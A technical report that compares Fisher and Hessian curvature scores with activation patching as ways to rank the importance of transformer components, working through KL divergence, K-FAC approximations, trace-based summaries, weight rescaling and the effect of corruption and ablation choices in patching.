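# Fisher and Hessian Scores versus Activation Patching as Measures of Component Importance

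## What is being compared, and why rank a network's components at all?

Fisher and Hessian scores and activation patching are two families of methods for ranking the parts of a trained neural network by importance. A Fisher or Hessian score is a curvature that measures how fast the network's predictions, or its loss, change when the trained weights of one part move slightly, averaged over many inputs. Activation patching keeps the weights fixed. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces one part's output with the output that the same part gives on another input, and measures how much the network's answer changes. Both methods give each part a score, and sorting the scores gives a ranking, but the two rankings need not agree. Working out when they should agree requires specifying exactly what changes, by how much, on which inputs and on what scale.

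### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for later layers to access the results of earlier ones.

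Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position it computes a weight for every position up to that one, averages the vectors there with those weights, passes the average through a learned linear map and adds the result to the current position's vector. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Leaving out a normalising step, one layer does this to the stream $x$:

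$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

Software usually computes all the heads of a layer together, stacking their results and multiplying by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one piece per head and adding each head's output to the stream separately gives the same answer. One can therefore remove, replace or score each head by itself.

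In this report, a component is any part of a network that gets a score as a unit, usually a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, spread evenly over 12 layers. Pythia-1B, a somewhat larger open model, has 16 layers with eight heads and one MLP layer each, for a total of 144 components. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, scored all 144 both by curvature and by intervention.

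After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to read each component's direct contribution from it. These direct contributions leave out much of a component's effect, because every later component also takes the stream as input and transforms it nonlinearly. Measuring a component's total effect on the output requires either changing something and running the network again or differentiating through everything downstream. Patching takes the first approach, and curvature scores rely on derivatives.

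A network's parameters are the weights and biases learned in training, and they are the same for every input. An activation is the vector that a component outputs on a particular input. One head of GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, and its activation at one position is a vector of 768 numbers. Changing a head's weights can affect the prediction only by changing the head's activations. But a change to the weights alters the activation on every input, by a different amount on each, whereas a patch overwrites the activation on one input with a vector the experimenter chooses.

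### Logits, loss and curvature

A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this difference to score GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, the text ends with "John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

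Training minimises a loss, which for a language model is $-\log p$ of the token that actually came next, averaged over text. The loss therefore needs a right answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not: it measures how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio under $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

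The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. When $p$ is the trained model's prediction and $q$ is the prediction after some change, it measures how much the prediction changed over the whole vocabulary, whether it got better or worse. Ji and colleagues also have a technical reason for using it in place of the loss. The trained model's divergence from itself is zero, so the model is exactly at a minimum of the divergence, while a real network is seldom exactly at a minimum of its loss.

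An example with one variable shows why the second derivative matters. Take a model with only two tokens, A and B, and let $w$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B. Suppose the trained model has $w = 0$, so each token has probability one half. If A is the right answer, the loss falls as $w$ rises, with a slope of $-\tfrac12$ at $w = 0$. This slope is the first derivative, or gradient, and for small steps it is nearly enough to predict the change in loss. The KL divergence from the trained prediction is $\log\cosh(w/2)$, which has its minimum at $w = 0$, so its slope there is zero. How steeply it rises near that minimum depends on the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, which here equals $\tfrac14$. The parabola with that curvature, $w^2/8$, is close to the true divergence at $w = 1$ (0.125 against 0.120) but well above it at $w = 4$ (2 against 1.33).

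For a function of many variables, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each variable, and the Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives, one for each pair of variables. A Hessian depends on both the function and the variables used to differentiate it, so papers that leave either unstated are hard to compare. The Fisher matrix is the Hessian of the average KL divergence with respect to the parameters, evaluated at their trained values.

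### What a ranking is for

One use of ranking is to find circuits. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour; Wang and colleagues found one with 26 heads for the Mary-and-John sentences. A brute-force search would test every subset, and 144 components have $2^{144}$ subsets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives this as the reason for the usual shortcut of scoring each component individually and sorting. Turning the sorted list into a circuit can be quite mechanical. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, sorted components by the absolute size of their scores and built circuits from the top 100, 200, 300 and so on. It then searched between those sizes for a circuit that reached 85% on a measure of how well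 the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Scores for single components, whichever method produces them, do not show what happens when several components are removed together. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do it when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first.

Other users rank components in order to change the weights. Pruning removes the least important components to make the network smaller or faster. Early studies reviewed by Ferrando and colleagues found that removing a significant fraction of a model's attention heads may hardly affect its performance. Editing instead targets the components that matter most. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced the recall of facts to MLP layers in the middle of the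 network, then rewrote the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. A ranking can also identify which weights to protect when a network must learn a new task without losing an old one. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) penalized changes to each weight, with a stronger penalty for weights that mattered more to the old task. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a recent survey of more than 200 papers by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts the uses of locating components into alignment, capability and efficiency.

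Ji and colleagues also want to watch abilities form during training. Researchers assemble circuits by hand, for one task and one saved state of the model at a time, and the result depends on which intervention they choose. A program can compute curvature for every component at every saved state, of which Pythia-1B has 154, but a change in curvature does not by itself show which computation changed. Researchers could monitor curvature automatically and use the slower interventions only where it changed, but this would work only if curvature closely tracked causal importance.

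### Two lineages

Curvature scores come from attempts to make networks smaller. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error caused by deleting it. They thought it far too laborious to delete each weight in turn and remeasure the error, even for a digit recogniser with about 2,600 parameters, so they estimated the change from the second derivatives of the error at the end of training. The curvature score thus began as a quicker way to estimate the effect of an intervention. Le Cun and his co-authors used only the second derivative for each weight on its own. In 1992, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* restored the terms for pairs of weights and noted that measuring error by KL divergence leads from the Hessian to the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix later became the more common choice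 because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain, it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives to compute, and never gives a negative curvature. They used only its diagonal, which has one number per weight. Martens and Grosse's *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) had already introduced K-FAC, a compact approximation that keeps the interactions within a layer, but its purpose was to speed up training rather than to rank components.

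Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the paths through which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may give patients a headache that leads them to take aspirin, which also affects the illness. The method separates the part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin from the rest. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to language models, with a neuron or an attention head in the role of the aspirin. They gave a model the prompt "The nurse said that", set a single neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured how the odds of "he" against "she" shifted. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restores one internal state at a time. The same year, Wang and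 colleagues used similar interventions to piece together a whole circuit. Patching also takes a lot of computation, because each component needs its own run of the network, so studies such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use gradients to estimate the scores of all components at once. Fisher and Hessian scores also use derivatives to avoid intervening on each component, but they measure curvature with respect to weights, whereas the patching estimates use the slope of a chosen output with respect to an activation.

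### Four differences

The two methods usually differ in the size of the change, its direction, the data averaged over, and the readout, which is the number computed from the output to score the change. None of these four differences is inherent to the methods. One can patch only a tenth of the way from one activation to the other, compute curvature on the same prompts that a patching study used, or score both methods by KL divergence. The comparison that follows treats the four differences separately because a mismatch between two rankings does not by itself show which difference caused it.

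The most obvious difference is the size of the change. Curvature describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, whereas a patch makes the whole replacement in one step. On the two-token curve above, the parabola was nearly exact at $w=1$ but one and a half times the true value at $w=4$.

Even if every change were tiny, the two measures could disagree because they cover different directions. A component has many thousands of parameters, and a score such as the Fisher trace adds up the curvatures along all of them, including directions in which no ordinary change of input would push the component's output. A patch moves the activation along one line, from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The network's output can be sensitive to changes in a component overall but insensitive to the change a patch makes, or the reverse.

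Researchers often average curvature over a broad sample of text but patch on prompts written to isolate one behaviour. A head that only copies names in sentences like the one about Mary and John will have little effect in most documents.

The readout is the easiest of the four to overlook. KL divergence measures changes in probability across the whole vocabulary and has no sign, whereas a logit difference compares two tokens and can go up or down. Wang and colleagues found heads that make the correct name less likely, and only a signed readout can distinguish them from heads that make it more likely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence as readouts, along with different ways of corrupting the prompt, and found that these choices change which components patching identifies. So there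 is no single patching ranking for a curvature ranking to match, and any report of agreement has to name the patching set-up it used.

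## What does a Fisher or Hessian score measure?

Curvature rankings also differ in which function researchers differentiate, which labels they average over, and how they reduce a huge matrix to one number per component. Most versions start from the KL divergence.

### From the KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Write $\theta$ for the trained parameters, $u$ for a small change to them, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the network's probability of token $y$ after text $x$. The average KL divergence between the trained and the perturbed predictions is

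$$K(u)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta+u}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The slope of $K$ at $u=0$ is minus the average gradient of $\log p_\theta$ over tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, the weights cancel the denominators:

$$\sum_y p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta=\sum_y\nabla p_\theta=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta=\nabla 1=0.$$

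Probabilities always sum to one, so whatever some tokens gain the others lose, and the first-order term vanishes. The second-order term remains:

$$K(u)=\tfrac12\,u^\top F u+O(\|u\|^3),\qquad F=-\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

A similar cancellation removes the second derivatives. By the quotient rule, $\nabla^2\log p=\nabla^2p/p-\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top$, and the average of $\nabla^2p/p$ over tokens is again zero. Therefore

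$$F=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\bigr].$$

This form explains the two advantages that Kirkpatrick and colleagues named. It contains only first derivatives, and $u^\top Fu$ cannot be negative because it is the average squared rate at which log-probabilities change as the parameters move along $u$.

The two-token model with logit difference $w$ provides a check. At $w=0$, the log-probabilities of A and B have slopes $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The average squared slope is therefore $\tfrac14$, which equals the curvature of $\log\cosh(w/2)$ at $w=0$.

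### Model labels, observed labels and the loss Hessian

In the formula for $F$, the token $y$ is drawn from the model's own prediction. Many implementations instead use the token that actually came next in the text, which gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. The two can differ greatly even for one parameter. At $w=3$, the two-token model gives A a probability of 0.953, and the Fisher value is $p_A(1-p_A)=0.045$. The empirical value is 0.0022 if the text continues with A, about 20 times smaller, and 0.907 if it continues with B, about 20 times larger. Using observed tokens therefore lowers the score of a component that matters mainly on text the network predicts well, and raises the score of one that matters mainly on text it predicts poorly.

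*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher can fail to converge to the true Fisher even when the model fits its data well, contrary to the usual defence of the approximation. In least-squares regression, as the fit becomes perfect, the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian of the loss. The two matrices do converge if the model can represent the true distribution exactly and has seen enough data to recover it, but Kunstner and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely in practice. The empirical Fisher also takes as much computation as an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher made by sampling one label from the model for each input.

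The names are also used inconsistently. Statisticians often say "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with observed inputs and model labels, which most machine-learning papers call the Fisher. Some re-implementations of K-FAC and of the weight-protection method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues use observed labels, so readers can't tell from the word "Fisher" in a paper which matrix its code computes.

The Hessian of the training loss is different again. Let $z$ be the logits, $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $y_m$ equal to 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

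$$\nabla^2L=\mathbb E\bigl[J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J\bigr]+\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_m(p_m-y_m)\,\nabla^2z_m\Bigr].$$

The part with $J$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the curvature the loss would have if the logits were linear in the parameters. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, because this matrix contains no labels, it equals the true Fisher matrix for any network with softmax outputs and the usual log loss. The remainder multiplies the curvature of each logit by the prediction error $p_m-y_m$. If the tokens came from the model's own distribution, that error would average to zero, which is why the Hessian of the KL divergence has no remainder. With observed tokens, the remainder is generally nonzero.

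The remainder can make the loss Hessian negative. Suppose the logit difference depends on one parameter through $w=\theta^2$, the right answer is A, and $\theta=0.5$. The Gauss–Newton part is 0.246 and the remainder is −0.876. Their sum, −0.63, is the second derivative and also the trace of this one-by-one Hessian. The slope at the same point is −0.438. A step of 0.1 in $\theta$ changes the loss by about −0.044 through the slope and −0.003 through the curvature, so a score made from the Hessian alone would omit nearly all of the change.

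Scores based on sampling have a related problem. Some researchers average the loss over random parameter settings near the trained one, favoring those with low loss, and subtract the loss at the trained setting. Ji and colleagues show that this difference can be negative even for an upward parabola, if the trained setting is far enough from the minimum. The KL divergence from the trained model's predictions avoids both problems.

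### K-FAC for one linear layer

The first weight matrix in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small is 768 by 3,072, or about 2.4 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces that matrix with two smaller ones that together have about 10 million entries.

Take a linear map $s=Wa$, where $a$ is the vector going in, and let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the output $s$. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises $s_i$ by $\epsilon a_j$ and leaves the other outputs alone. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $W_{ij}$ is thus $g_ia_j$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product $ga^\top$. The Fisher entry for a pair of weights is an average of four factors, which Martens and Grosse replaced by a product of two averages:

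$$F_{(ij),(kl)}=\mathbb E[g_ig_k\,a_ja_l]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[g_ig_k]\;\mathbb E[a_ja_l]=G_{ik}A_{jl}.$$

In matrix form, this is $F\approx G\otimes A$, where block $(i,k)$ of the Kronecker product $G\otimes A$ is $G_{ik}A$. This order assumes the weights are listed row by row. Listing them column by column gives $A\otimes G$. Dangel and colleagues present both because the literature and the usual software follow different conventions.

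A two-by-two example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two inputs are equally common. On one of them $a=(2,0)$ and $g=\pm(1,0)$, where the sign depends on which of two equally likely tokens one draws. On the other, $a=(0,1)$ and $g=\pm(0,2)$. With the weights in the order $W_{11},W_{12},W_{21},W_{22}$, the exact matrix is

$$F=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0,\,0,\,2).$$

The K-FAC factors are $A=\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $G=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$, and their product is

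$$G\otimes A=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,\tfrac14,\,4,\,1).$$

K-FAC ranks $W_{21}$ at the top, although its true curvature is zero. This weight carries the first input number to the second output number, but the prediction is insensitive to that output whenever the input is nonzero. K-FAC averages the activation and gradient factors separately, so its score does not reflect that the activation and gradient for this weight are never nonzero together. If each activation had occurred equally often with each gradient, $A$ and $G$ would have been unchanged and K-FAC would have been exact.

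*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) points out that K-FAC requires independence only between products of activations and products of gradients. *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) states a stronger assumption, that a layer's input is independent of the gradient at its output. This would be sufficient, but *Towards Guided Descent* notes that it is false because activations influence gradients. When labels are sampled from the model, $g$ averages to zero on every input, so $a$ and $g$ are uncorrelated. This holds in the example, but K-FAC still fails there because the squares of $a$ and $g$ are correlated.

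Martens and Grosse did not expect the approximation to become exact under any realistic assumptions. They expressed the error in terms of higher-order cumulants, statistics that vanish when the variables are jointly Gaussian, and measured it on a small digit classifier. The total error over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers was 2,894, compared with an upper bound of 4,135 implied by the cumulants. The approximation still reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix.

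A language model applies the same weights at every position of a text, so the gradient of the text's total log-probability is a sum over positions, $\sum_t g_ta_t^\top$, and its square includes products of terms from different positions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used K-FAC to edit memorised text out of a model. It collected $A$ and $G$ position by position over about 20 million tokens, and averages of this kind omit the products between positions.

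K-FAC makes the directions of high and low curvature easy to find. If $G$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $A$ has eigenvalues $\mu_j$, then $G\otimes A$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i\mu_j$, one for each pair. These sum to $\mathrm{tr}\,G\cdot\mathrm{tr}\,A$, which is the average squared length of the gradient times the average squared length of the activation. The exact trace is instead the average of the product, $\mathbb E[\|g\|^2\|a\|^2]$. In the two-by-two example, K-FAC gives a trace of 6.25, while the exact trace is 4.

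### From a matrix to one number per component

A component's score summarises $F_c$, the block of $F$ whose rows and columns belong to that component's parameters. The most common summary is the trace, the sum of the block's eigenvalues. If every parameter of the component receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $r$, the average KL divergence is about $\tfrac12r^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_c$. Ji and colleagues call half the trace the "Fisher trace", which leaves the ranking unchanged. The trace can be estimated without constructing the matrix, by averaging $z^\top F_cz$ over random standard Gaussian vectors $z$, because automatic differentiation can compute $F_cz$ directly.

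Since the trace is a sum over parameters, it has more terms for larger components. An attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million parameters and an MLP layer about 33.6 million. In the final model, the half-trace that Ji and colleagues measured is 0.191 for the MLP in the first layer and 0.054 for the first head in that layer, so the MLP ranks higher. Dividing by the number of parameters reverses the order, and the head's score is then about 4.5 times the MLP's.

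The gain Fisher covers a single direction. Multiplying a component's output by $1+\gamma$ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ by $1+\gamma$, which is the parameter change $u=\gamma\,w_{\text{out}}$. The divergence is then about $\tfrac12\gamma^2F_{gg}$, with

$$F_{gg}=w_{\text{out}}^\top F_c\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

A component can have a large trace but a small gain Fisher. This happens if later layers hardly respond to what the component currently writes into the residual stream but would respond strongly if a change in its weights turned that output in another direction.

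One can also take the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature along the steepest direction of unit length, or count the eigenvalues above some threshold. Ji and colleagues use a smooth version of the count. If $\mu_i$ are now the eigenvalues of $F_c$, it is

$$q(t)=\frac12\sum_i\frac{t\mu_i}{1+t\mu_i}.$$

Each direction with curvature well above $1/t$ adds about one half to $q$, and directions well below it add almost nothing. When $t$ is so small that every $t\mu_i$ is small, $q$ reduces to $\tfrac12t\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_c$ and ranks components in the same order as the trace. At large $t$, $q$ acts as a count of the directions above the threshold $1/t$. But the eigenvalues in Pythia-1B have no gap to suggest where to put that threshold. For a typical component, $q$ grows about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $t$ over the range in which Ji and colleagues use it as a count.

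These summaries can rank the same two components in opposite orders. Suppose head P has four parameter directions with curvatures 9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and head Q has four with curvatures 4, 4, 4 and 0.5. Suppose also that scaling P's output moves its parameters along its highest-curvature direction, scaling Q's output moves its parameters along its lowest-curvature direction, and each head's vector of output weights has length one.

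| Summary | Head P | Head Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 9.3 | 12.5 | Q |
| Largest eigenvalue | 9 | 4 | P |
| Directions with curvature above 1 | 1 | 3 | Q |
| Directions with curvature above 5 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Gain Fisher | 9 | 0.5 | P |

Q has the larger trace because it is fairly sensitive in most directions, while nearly all of P's sensitivity lies in one. Which of the two ranks higher by the count depends on the threshold.

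A count of constrained directions also discards magnitude. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter, $\theta=1$, whose output is a Gaussian with mean $s\theta$ and variance one. The count is one for every positive $s$, but setting the parameter to zero causes a KL divergence of $s^2/2$, which can take any positive value.

K-FAC is better suited to estimating the trace than the largest eigenvalue or the count. A head has separate query, key, value and output matrices, and the sum of their K-FAC traces estimates the trace of the whole head, because a trace uses only diagonal entries. The largest eigenvalue and the count also depend on the entries that link one matrix to another, which K-FAC sets to zero when it treats each matrix separately.

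### Information that is not in the score

Like the KL divergence, these numbers have no sign. The expression $u^\top Fu$ is the same for $u$ and $-u$, so a small change that favours the correct token gets the same score as the opposite change, which disfavours it. The slope of the loss distinguishes the two changes, but a curvature score does not include the slope.

The Fisher matrix also does not compare inputs. It is an average over texts taken one at a time, so it does not represent what a component would have output on a different text. For example, swapping Mary and John in a sentence changes a head's output in a specific direction and by a specific amount, but neither can be recovered from the head's Fisher trace.

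Everything beyond the quadratic term is missing as well, including interactions that appear only when two components change a lot together. Ji and colleagues constructed a family of models with eight output tokens in which two components have gains $a$ and $b$, and the exact divergence is

$$K(a,b)=\log\cosh a+\log\cosh b+\log\cosh(\kappa ab).$$

The Fisher matrix in $a$ and $b$ is the identity for every value of $\kappa$, so each component has a gain Fisher of 1 and the matrix shows no coupling. But at $a=b=1$ the divergence is 0.87 when $\kappa=0$ and 3.18 when $\kappa=3$. Even the full Fisher matrix therefore cannot distinguish these two models.

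### Rescaling the weights

The trace, the largest eigenvalue and the count all depend on the units used to measure the parameters. If two successive linear layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, multiplying $W_1$ by a positive constant $c$ and $W_2$ by $1/c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. (This also holds with a ReLU between the layers, which sets negative numbers to zero, because $\max(0,cs)=c\max(0,s)$.) A unit step in $cW_1$ has the same effect as a step of size $1/c$ in $W_1$, so every curvature in that layer is divided by $c^2$. Every curvature in the other layer is multiplied by $c^2$. If both layers started with a trace of 1, then $c=10$ gives them traces of 0.01 and 100, and $c=0.1$ gives them 100 and 0.01, so either layer can rank first depending on $c$.

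The same trick works inside one attention head, whose linear map is the product of a value matrix and an output matrix. Scaling the value matrix and its bias by $c$ and the output matrix by $1/c$ leaves the head's output unchanged on every input. If each matrix originally contributed 1 to the head's trace, their total rises from 2 to 100.01 at $c=10$. The head could move from near the bottom of a ranking to the top with no change in its behaviour.

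The trace of the Fisher matrix depends on how the weights are scaled, because it sums over directions of unit length in the weights and rescaling changes which steps have unit length. The reputation of Fisher-based methods for being independent of scaling comes from training. Martens's *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) discusses this invariance as a property of natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so that factors of $c$ cancel. The KL divergence caused by one specific change to the function is also the same in any coordinates.

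One remedy, used by Ji and colleagues, is to measure displacements of each weight matrix in units of the root-mean-square of its entries. Multiplying a matrix by $c$ multiplies this unit by $c$ and divides the curvature by $c^2$, so the rescaled curvature stays the same. Le Cun, Denker and Solla's saliency for deleting a weight, half the curvature times the square of the weight, is unchanged for the same reason. But Ji and colleagues take their units from the final model and use them throughout training, which affected the curves they measured in Pythia-1B. Using one unit per matrix also corrects only for uniform rescaling. Multiplying a single row of the value matrix by a constant and dividing the matching column of the output matrix by the same constant leaves the head's function unchanged but can change its trace in these units.

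The gain Fisher does not change under any of these transformations, because it describes a percentage change in the component's output rather than a distance in its weights. Ji and colleagues show that it stays the same under any change of basis in a head's value matrix that the output matrix undoes. It does this by measuring only one direction among the roughly two million available to a head in Pythia-1B.

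## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching measures how much a chosen output changes when one component's activation takes a different value, usually the value it has on another input. Let $M_x(a)$ be the readout when the network runs on input $x$ and the component outputs $a$. If $a$ is the component's ordinary activation on $x$ and $a+\delta$ is the replacement, the patching effect is

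$$M_x(a+\delta)-M_x(a).$$

The experimenter sets only this one activation. Every later component recomputes its output from the altered residual stream, so the effect includes all the routes by which the component influences the answer. Attribution patching estimates this difference by multiplying the gradient of $M_x$ by $\delta$. The subscript in $M_x$ matters because the same two activations can give different effects when the rest of the network is processing a different input.

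### Three runs on one pair of prompts

Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the corrupted prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". They differ in one name, and the correct answer switches from Mary to John. The readout is the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. Scoring one attention head takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save the head's activation at every position.
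2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the readout.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the head's activation with the saved one, and record the readout.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.75 in the patched run. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The effect is 1.75. To compare pairs of prompts, researchers usually divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

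$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{-1.75+3.5}{3.5+3.5}=0.25.$$

A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored the full clean difference. A head that works against the correct name gets a negative score. The experimenter repeats the third run for each head and averages the scores over many pairs.

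We can also use the same pair in the opposite direction, running the clean prompt with the head's activation from the corrupted one. Suppose the logit difference then falls from 3.5 to 2.8. That drop of 0.7 is 0.10 of the gap, so the same head looks less than half as important as it did in the restoring direction. Researchers call the restoring direction denoising, and it shows whether a clean activation is enough to bring back the behaviour. The damaging direction is called noising, and it shows whether the behaviour depends on that activation.

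The two directions can disagree completely. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, restoring one fixes the corrupted run, but damaging one does nothing to the clean run. If the answer requires both heads, damaging either one breaks the clean run, but restoring only one doesn't fix the corrupted run. In a network trained on astronomical data, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found that the two directions agreed for block 1 and differed for later blocks. Damaging any single later block removed at most 3.6% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. But that gap was very large, and damaging block 2 lowered the share of variance explained from 0.931 to 0.892, a drop equal to 62% of the model's gain from multimodal data. A change with a small normalised score may therefore still matter on another scale.

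### The choice of prompts

Patching can detect only the parts of the computation that differ between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. It uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct answer and one that swaps its content.

The sentences about Mary and John can also be corrupted in several ways. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead replaced all three mentions with three unrelated names, which removes the repetition. Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that the choice of corruption determines whether patching detects the three "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, patching missed most of these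 heads, but when they corrupted the two names in the first clause, almost every technique found all three. They suggested that each corruption traces different information, and that corrupting the names in the first clause traces the names themselves.

They also compared swapping names with the older practice of adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak at MLP layers around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was hardly visible, and across settings it was two to five times lower. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the clearer result.

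Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training. On clean prompts, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, their attention was split between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. The name movers depend on four earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda restored the values of those four heads, the normalised logit difference recovered fully after a swap (1.04) but only halfway after noise (0.49). This evidence is tentative, as they acknowledged, but it is a good reason to follow their recommendation and use swaps, in which both prompts are ordinary text.

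The result applies to the prompts tested, whichever corruption is used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) argue that ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on those prompts, but does not yet establish a unique location for the behaviour.

### Zero, mean or another input's activation

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation sets $\delta=-a$. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on a randomly drawn input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation, so a component with a large constant output can rank high under zero ablation and low under mean ablation. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components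 rely on the average as a constant. They averaged activations over the prompts with three unrelated names, which kept the information that a head outputs a name but removed the information about which name.

According to Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replacing an activation can do harm in two ways. It deletes the original information, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that raises the loss least. For the median component on the Mary-and-John task, this "optimal" ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. By their argument, most of the damage from zeroing a component came from spoofing rather than from the missing information.

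The rankings changed as well. Li and Janson compared each ablation with patching from prompts that had different random names:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with prompt-pair patching |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

A curvature ranking could therefore match one of these interventions much better than another.

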